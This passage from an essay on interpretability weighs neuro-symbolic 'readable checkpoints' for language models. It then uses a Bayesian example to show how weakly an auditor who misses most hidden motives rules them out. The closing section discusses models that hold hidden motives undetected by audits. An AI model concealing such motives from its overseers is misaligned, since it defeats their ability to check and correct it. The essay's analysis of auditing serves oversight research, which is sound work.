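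*Neuro-symbolic models* could provide readable checkpoints by combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. NLProlog, an existing example, produces a proof in readable steps and uses a neural network within each step to judge how similar two expressions are. Making every part of a language model readable would probably reduce its capacity too much. Models appear to fit far more concepts into each list of activations than the list has numbers, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Allowing only one concept per number would prevent this. Yang would therefore leave most of the network unreadable between checkpoints.

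Yang argues for the proposal without testing it, and acknowledges that nobody knows how to build such a model with the range of a chatbot. The Cyc project began writing down general knowledge as rules in the 1980s and never covered nearly as much as a language model does. Rules are also poorly suited to matters of degree, such as whether two words mean nearly the same thing or, presumably, whether a reply is warm. Checkpoints therefore seem more promising for handling refunds than for consoling people.

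### Partial readings and full accounts

The understanding view can be right about some kinds of control even without a full account of the model. Anthropic's researchers used a tool to trace the Russian replies to faulty training data. The tool often invents details, but they didn't have to trust its descriptions because they could look for the data. Similarly, a dashboard that shows a chatbot's guess at a user's age can be useful because the user knows their age and can correct the guess.

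A partial reading is much weaker evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor finds such a motive 15% of the time when it exists and never reports one when it doesn't. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive falls only to 8.6%:

0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 0.086

An auditor who found 95% of hidden motives would reduce the chance to about 0.6%. Better tools could achieve that without explaining the whole model, but researchers would have to test them on many models with known motives and show that the results carried over to new ones. Only someone who wants to rule out every hidden motive, including kinds nobody has thought to test for, would need a nearly complete explanation of the model.
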